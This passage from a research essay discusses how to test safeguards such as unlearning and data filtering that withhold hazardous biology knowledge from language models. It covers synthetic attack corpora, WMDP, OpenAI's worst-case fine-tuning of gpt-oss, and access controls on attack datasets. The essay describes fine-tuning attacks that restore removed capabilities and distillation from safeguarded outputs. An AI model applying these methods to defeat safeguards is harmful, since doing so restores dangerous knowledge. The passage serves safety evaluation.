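The clearest evidence comes from harmless subjects. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about them. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's score from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the collection, which the model answered without access to the texts. Training on the original texts alone lowered its score.

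GPT-4 might have supplied some of the answers from its own knowledge of the books. It answered 51.3% of the questions correctly from memory and 86.1% when given the texts. The trained Llama model scored higher than GPT-4 did from memory, so the generated text probably contained a good deal of information from the documents.

It may seem odd that text with no new facts helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that it rearranges the facts. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, the generated text can state the link between A and C directly. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of such links that the trained model knows is about

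$$p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\Big)$$

where $t$ is the amount of generated text, $p$ is the share of links that the documents state, and $C$ depends on how many more follow from them. Some links turn up in the generated text sooner than others, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion that turn up at rate $a_k$. As $t$ grows, the total levels off at $p + C$. Unless the writing model adds knowledge of its own, more text can't take the trained model beyond what the documents imply.

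The form of the text also matters. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure trivia questions. It generated about four billion words with each method and trained for 20,000 steps.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
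| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study texts | 63.3% to 66.3% |

In Chen and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models, paraphrases did no better than the original wording, but most of the knowledge those models regained was knowledge that unlearning had not removed. Rewording may matter more when a model has to learn the facts rather than recover them. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on the original papers twice, so training on the same papers in other forms might have raised the scores further.

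Lin and colleagues' result may not carry over fully, though. Llama's original training data probably included the Wikipedia articles several times, so some of the gain may be better recall of facts the model had already partly learned. With ordinary fine-tuning settings, scores also fell substantially when the researchers added four or sixteen times as many articles. Scores could fall in the same way with a corpus of 24,453 research papers.

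Larger models seem to need less generated text. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on text about the collection that Yang and colleagues had used. They estimate that, to match a model that can look up the documents, the 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much generated text as original text, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, since the runs stopped at 88 million tokens, roughly 50 times the original. If the trend holds for research papers, a filter that withstands an attack on a 7-billion-parameter model may protect a larger one less well.

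### Turning papers into questions and answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had trouble using the raw WMDP corpora to unlearn hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspect that the forget and retain texts differed in too many ways besides their subject. The model could then meet the training objective by separating the texts on some irrelevant feature, with little change in its answers to test questions.

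To remove those differences, they had Google's Gemini Flash write questions and answers from passages in all four WMDP corpora and from Wikipedia. The questions generated from the forget corpus became the new forget set. The new retain set was half questions generated from the retain corpus and half Wikitext.

The problem arose in unlearning, so this experience doesn't show that raw papers make poor attack data. But a defender who unlearns from questions suppresses that format in particular, and Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the attack used the suppressed format. An evaluator who attacks such a model only with papers could overstate the safeguard's strength. Lee and colleagues attacked with both raw text and generated questions, and report the best attack's result for each model. That is a sound way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't isolate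 the effect of format.

Converting the corpus can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. A model that writes questions from the papers behind WMDP's biology test may recreate part of that test. Fine-tuning on questions also gives the attacked model practice in recalling facts on request.

Han and colleagues measured this practice effect separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on generated documents about the articles and books, then repeated the training with an equal share of generated questions from a medical dataset. The model scored higher for the same amount of text about the books, even though the medical questions contained nothing about them. Questions about the books helped even more, so they probably taught facts as well.

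An evaluator can fine-tune a filtered model on generated questions about an unrelated subject. The resulting gain estimates how much of the main attack's effect comes from practice at answering questions.

### Writing from memory

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used model-written text for defence rather than attack. GPT-4o-mini wrote a forget set without source documents, and they compared it with WMDP's expert-selected text using three unlearning methods on two models. Their measure gives equal weight to the fall in the WMDP score and the preservation of general ability.

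In biology, the expert text did better in five of the six comparisons. With RMU on Llama-3-8B, the expert text cut the WMDP score from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the generated text cut it only to 49.2%. In cybersecurity, most results were close. The biology corpus's greater overlap with the test may explain some of the difference between the two fields. For *Harry Potter*, the generated text worked better than excerpts from the novels.

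A good forget set may not be good attack data. A forget set only has to call up knowledge that the model already has, so a few errors may do little harm. The same is true of text used to attack a safeguard that hides knowledge. Hu and colleagues, for example, partly reversed unlearning with GPT-4-written background text that left out the answers. But if a filter has kept the knowledge out of a model, the attack text has to state the facts correctly.

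Models' claims about obscure subjects are less reliable, or at least harder to check. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other selected websites. For GPT-5-mini, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. They neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 30.5%, which may be true or invented. The supported share fell from 94.0% for subjects one link away from the starting article to 56.0% for those six links away.

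Much of specialist biology is probably as obscure as those distant subjects. An evaluator would need experts to check a generated corpus, which brings back some of the work that generating it was meant to avoid. An attacker can skip the checking, but then the attacked model also learns the errors in the corpus.

Different models also write about different things. Although Saeed and Razniewski started all three models from the same article, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. A corpus from one model could therefore miss much of a field, and an attack that uses it could fail for that reason.

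Text written by a model probably can't teach much that the model doesn't express. Lee and colleagues made models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and then trained new models to imitate the unlearned ones. The new models learned the missing abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models relearned them, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never had them.

Text from a model that avoids hazardous subjects is weak attack data for a test, because if the attack fails, an attacker with an unrestricted writing model might still succeed. Even a safeguarded model's text can still help an attacker. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier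 model.

### False documents that raised scores

Generated text can raise a model's WMDP score even if it teaches the model nothing true. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false biology documents, which they mixed into the last phase of their filtered models' original training. They wanted to strengthen their filter and tried misinformation because it had worked in an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic, but the documents often raised the models' scores.

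In multiple-choice tests, the false documents seemed to slow fine-tuning attacks slightly. They brought no benefit on the other tests, and O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the documents improved on filtering alone.

They suspect that familiarity with the subject helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also think they failed to implant coherent false beliefs because Claude rewrote the documents one at a time, without a common plan. No separate experiment directly supports either explanation.

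If a filtered model gains a few points on a test after fine-tuning on model-written biology text, it may have learned hazardous facts or only become better at guessing. To tell the difference, an evaluator could repeat the attack with a false version of the same corpus, after experts have confirmed that it contains none of the right answers. A similar gain would suggest that the improvement came from familiarity with the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the model can also learn wrong answers from the false text, which can hide some of the effect of familiarity.

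### What a sound test would control

A direct test would attack the same filtered model with a generated corpus and with a human-written corpus of the same size. Evaluators should match the amount of unique text as well as the total number of tokens. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) illustrates why in a harmless setting, further training on Portuguese text. Each model trained on 40 billion tokens. One condition used 10 billion original tokens plus 30 billion rewritten ones, and the other repeated the same 10 billion original tokens to reach the total. As the paper acknowledges, the rewritten condition had much more unique text, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of variety.

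*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used corpora that were more closely matched in size, at about 5 million tokens each. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on text it had generated without a prompt. Human-written text did not produce the same gains. The model's own text could hardly have given it new knowledge, so the training probably helped it make better use of abilities it already had. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B at mathematics or code.

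Evaluators could use text written by the safeguarded model itself as another control. If the model scores higher on WMDP after training on this text, it has either recovered hidden knowledge or become better at taking the test.

The study also shows why one writing model isn't enough. Text from Qwen2.5-7B helped the small Qwen model more than text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, and text from LLaMA often made that model worse. These differences were clearest for skills such as mathematics and code, so they may be smaller for facts.

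The evaluator should also test the writing model on the benchmark questions before it writes anything, as Yang and colleagues did. If it can answer few of them, text it writes from memory is unlikely to teach the attacked model the answers, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the safeguard works. If it can answer most of them, the evaluator has to consider whether it knows the subject or saw the benchmark in training. WMDP is public, so a writing model may reproduce its questions without being asked to.

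Alemohammad and colleagues guarded against such leakage by removing text that shared eight-word sequences with the benchmarks. They then compared training on the samples most similar to a mathematics test with training on the least similar, and the gains were nearly the same. Word matching misses paraphrased questions, so an evaluator of hazardous knowledge would also want new questions that the text-writing model can't have seen. If researchers generate the corpus from the benchmark itself, leakage is certain unless they keep the scored questions out.

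Researchers could compare human-written and generated text without using hazardous material. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose base version was trained only on English text published before 1931. One task is to turn raw text into material that teaches the model later facts. The test covers 1,000 facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Because the base model was not trained on these facts, any large gain should come from new learning rather than recovery of old knowledge. The benchmark trains Talkie to match the answers of a copy that is given the source text, so a study of attack data would have to repeat the test with ordinary fine-tuning.

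## Should attack datasets be published?

Other researchers need the attack corpus to repeat a fine-tuning test or to check how many of the test questions the corpus answers. But if experts selected the texts for their relevance to dangerous biology, publishing the collection saves an attacker that work. Access should therefore depend on how hazardous the text is. Evaluators can publish harmless text, training settings and summary statistics. They should share expert selections of hazardous literature only with researchers who identify themselves. An independent body should run any tests that need more dangerous material and keep that material private.

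### What researchers release now

Most projects publish some of their data and hold back the rest. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that helped create WMDP, shares the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection includes the questions, the retain corpora and separate forget corpora for biology and cybersecurity, but no chemistry corpus. Li and colleagues describe no forget set for chemistry. They did not try to unlearn it because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities.

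Researchers have to apply for the biology forget set through a form run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Applicants give their name, email address and affiliations, and list every collaborator who may have access. They agree not to pass the papers to anyone else without permission. The vetting is probably light, since people without an affiliation can enter "N/A" and SecureBio invites applicants to email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours.

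The restriction makes some experiments harder for outsiders to repeat. Łucki's *Datasets and models corresponding to project on jailbreaking unlearning* contains seven public datasets. Judging by their names, one comes from the cybersecurity forget set and none from the biology forget set. Anyone can therefore fine-tune an RMU model on general biology, as Łucki and colleagues did, but they have to apply for access before repeating the attack that used five forget-set samples.

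O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which probably means the documents their filter removed, and redacted parts of some prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published much less about their attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

| Project | Public | Restricted or withheld |
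|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Questions, retain corpora, some unlearned models | Biology forget set (on application), 122 sensitive questions, the record of which paper each question came from |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Models, code, most prompts | Removed documents, parts of some prompts |
| Wallace and colleagues | Results, a general description of the method, names of the public datasets used | Fine-tuned models, internal training data, most training settings |

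### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict text. They also let the model search the web. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills who can spend millions of dollars on computing.

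According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

O'Brien and colleagues say that the study by Wallace and colleagues omits the number of examples, the batch size and the number of steps. This is not quite right for cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues report training on 264 hacking challenges. For biology, they name their public sources, including WMDP's biology and chemistry sets, and describe several internal ones, but they do not say how much data they used.

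The missing data could hide errors in either direction. The fine-tuned model outscored OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the company's four main biology tests, by one point. That test covers practical laboratory know-how, and OpenAI created it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which also worked on one of the training datasets. Outsiders can't check whether the test and that dataset overlap. If they do, the score makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

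An attack with poor data would make the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data were fairly small and did not cover all the relevant skills. They also think that restoring the hazardous biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data might have raised its scores further. An attacker with a good corpus of the missing text might therefore do better than they did.

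Wallace and colleagues limited their account to "high-level details" so that the benefits of publishing would outweigh the help to attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the fine-tuned models and perhaps the internal data, but a weaker reason to withhold the amount of data and the number of training steps. A capable attacker can find workable settings by trial and error, and readers need these figures to compare the attack with others.

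### The case for publishing everything

Researchers who favour openness argue that nobody can correct a test they can't repeat. Hossain and colleagues describe a crisis of reproducible evaluation in this field and released TamperBench, an open toolkit that runs a set of attacks from a single script. Li and colleagues made a similar argument for WMDP, saying that private evaluations hold back research and cover so few routes to misuse that researchers can infer little about the rest from a low score.

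The case of TAR supports publishing attack datasets. Qi and colleagues exposed its weaknesses by rerunning the original attacks with the same forget set and code. Without that material, they would have had to build their own attack, and TAR's developers could have blamed any difference in results on the data.

But the argument is stronger for some datasets than for others. TamperBench's main comparison concerns refusal, which a few dozen examples of compliance can undo. Publishing such examples does little harm because many collections already exist. For attacks on a filtered model, however, text that makes a better test is also more useful to an attacker.

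Li and colleagues accepted this limit because they reasoned that a public dataset of truly sensitive information would make attackers more capable. For each biology and chemistry question, two additional experts judged whether it was sensitive, and the team also had the benchmark assessed under US export controls.

### What does an application form protect?

The papers in the biology forget set are already public, so SecureBio's form can hide only which 24,453 papers in the biomedical literature were selected as relevant.

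How much restricting a dataset helps depends on the safeguard. Ten excerpts of general biology undo RMU almost as well as text from the forget set does, so restricting the forget set hardly protects an RMU model. If a model's training data was filtered, the attacker has to supply the missing facts. Training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, so an attacker needs text on the subject, and a published dataset saves the work of finding it. It is unclear how much worse a less carefully selected dataset would do.

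A form also stops web crawlers from copying the corpus into the training data of future models, which would then learn the subject their developers may be trying to filter out.

Organisations already use similar checks for access to AI models. Li and colleagues suggested that companies offer the public an unlearned model and give approved users, such as virologists, the full model after checking their identity and intentions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses. According to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the research organisation takes up to 30 days to review applications to work with restricted keywords or sequences.

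These checks give more control over models than over data. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what approved users do and cut them off, but once SecureBio has sent someone the papers, it can only rely on that person's promise. A determined attacker could lie on the form, though the form probably deters casual misuse and leaves a record of who has the corpus. That seems proportionate for published papers on proxy topics, but text that was dangerous in itself would need stronger protection.

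SecureBio's form could also make the test more useful. WMDP does not list the source paper for each question, so evaluators can't easily remove those papers from an attack corpus. Sharing this information with approved applicants would add little risk, since they already have the papers, but publishing it openly would reveal part of the selection.

### Could an independent body run the attack?

Keeping a corpus private also has a scientific advantage, since defenders can't tailor a safeguard to text they have never seen. A corpus chosen by other experts might also reveal topics that O'Brien and colleagues' filter missed because the WMDP papers barely cover them.

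An independent body could hold such a corpus, fine-tune developers' models on it and publish the scores without releasing the text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has people with the necessary skills. O'Brien and colleagues' study had ten authors, seven of them affiliated with the institute, but they were testing a safeguard that their own team had built.

SecureBio worked with Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI to run four further biology tests on gpt-oss before and after fine-tuning. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These tests provided useful evidence that didn't rely on OpenAI's own test questions, but OpenAI still chose the training data and carried out the attack. If the attack was too weak, the scores would be too low however carefully SecureBio had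 designed its tests.

A fully independent attack could also fail. TAR's original evaluators had suitable text but missed the settings that made it work, and an institute could make the same mistake. It should therefore publish its learning rates, number of runs and amount of distinct text. A second body could also check the result using a different corpus. For an open-weight model, both would have to finish testing before the release.

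### Releasing identifiers or statistics

A list of document identifiers is often enough for others to rebuild a corpus of harmless text, but publishing one for the WMDP biology papers would reveal what the form protects, since anyone could look up the papers.

Replacing the identifiers with hashes, which are codes that nobody can reverse directly, would not solve the problem. PubMed numbers its papers with at most eight digits, so there are fewer than 100 million possibilities. An ordinary computer could hash every number and see which ones matched.

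A single hash of the whole corpus is much safer. It reveals nothing useful about individual papers, and approved researchers can use it to confirm that they have the same version. Versions matter even for public data. An early version of the WMDP paper describes 4,157 questions, including 1,520 in biology, while the conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668, with 1,273 in biology. Two teams could therefore both report a "WMDP" score after using different tests.

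Researchers can answer many of a reader's questions with summary statistics, without revealing which texts they selected. The most useful statistics are the number of distinct tokens, the kinds of source, and the share of test questions that can be answered from the corpus. Measuring that share requires access to the corpus, so readers have to trust the result.

Publishing a small sample can also help. O'Brien and colleagues printed 100 random entries from their filter's list of 6,178 keywords. The sample contains general terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which helps explain why the keyword rule caught so many harmless documents. However, neither statistics nor samples allow others to repeat the attack.

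### Harmless stand-ins

Evaluators can avoid the conflict by testing safeguards on a harmless subject and publishing everything. Li and colleagues provide forget corpora for economics, law and physics, drawn from openly licensed textbooks. They tested a predecessor of RMU on each subject and measured its effect on a related subject that the model was meant to retain, but they did not run a fine-tuning attack.

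| Subject unlearned | Score on that subject | Score on a neighbouring subject |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 32.4% |

The choice of stand-in for biology can change the result of a test. The method looks precise when tested on physics, but when tested on law it destroyed most of the model's knowledge of a related field. The physics result is also weaker evidence of precision than it seems, because the model knew little physics or mathematics to begin with. An evaluator who tested only one of these subjects could have wrongly predicted how the method would work on biology.

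*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while preserving knowledge of biology. For the attack, they fine-tuned the models on medical papers from an open collection, and for each model they chose the learning rate that let it match an unprotected model in the fewest steps.

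They compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and about one seven-thousandth to match the token-filtered model. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

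The general ranking probably carries over to hazardous biology, since filtered models took more fine-tuning to break than models with safeguards added after training in both domains. The size of the advantage is less likely to carry over. Document filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' biology tests, but only about 1.5 times as much as RMU in the medical tests. The subject may not explain this difference, because the two studies also used different model sizes, unlearning methods and measures of success.

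Medicine is also a broader field than hazardous biology, which could favour the filter, because Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems less durable for narrower topics. Medical text is plentiful, so the experiment can't show whether a shortage of good text would stop an attacker. A developer who wanted to filter hazardous tokens would need labelled examples to train the classifier, and would again depend on experts and restricted text to get them.

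In the medical test, Rathi and Radford took the RMU forget set, the attack text and the text for measuring medical prediction all from PubMed, so some of the recovery could be familiarity with the style of research papers. Because this material is harmless, other researchers can repeat the attack with textbooks or patient leaflets and see whether the ranking holds.

Stand-ins are therefore most useful for working out details of the method, such as which learning rates to try and how to separate the attack text from the questions. To find out whether a result transfers, evaluators could run the same attack on a few models in both the harmless and the restricted domain. If the safeguards ranked in the same order in both, evaluators would have a stronger reason to test later models mainly in the harmless domain.
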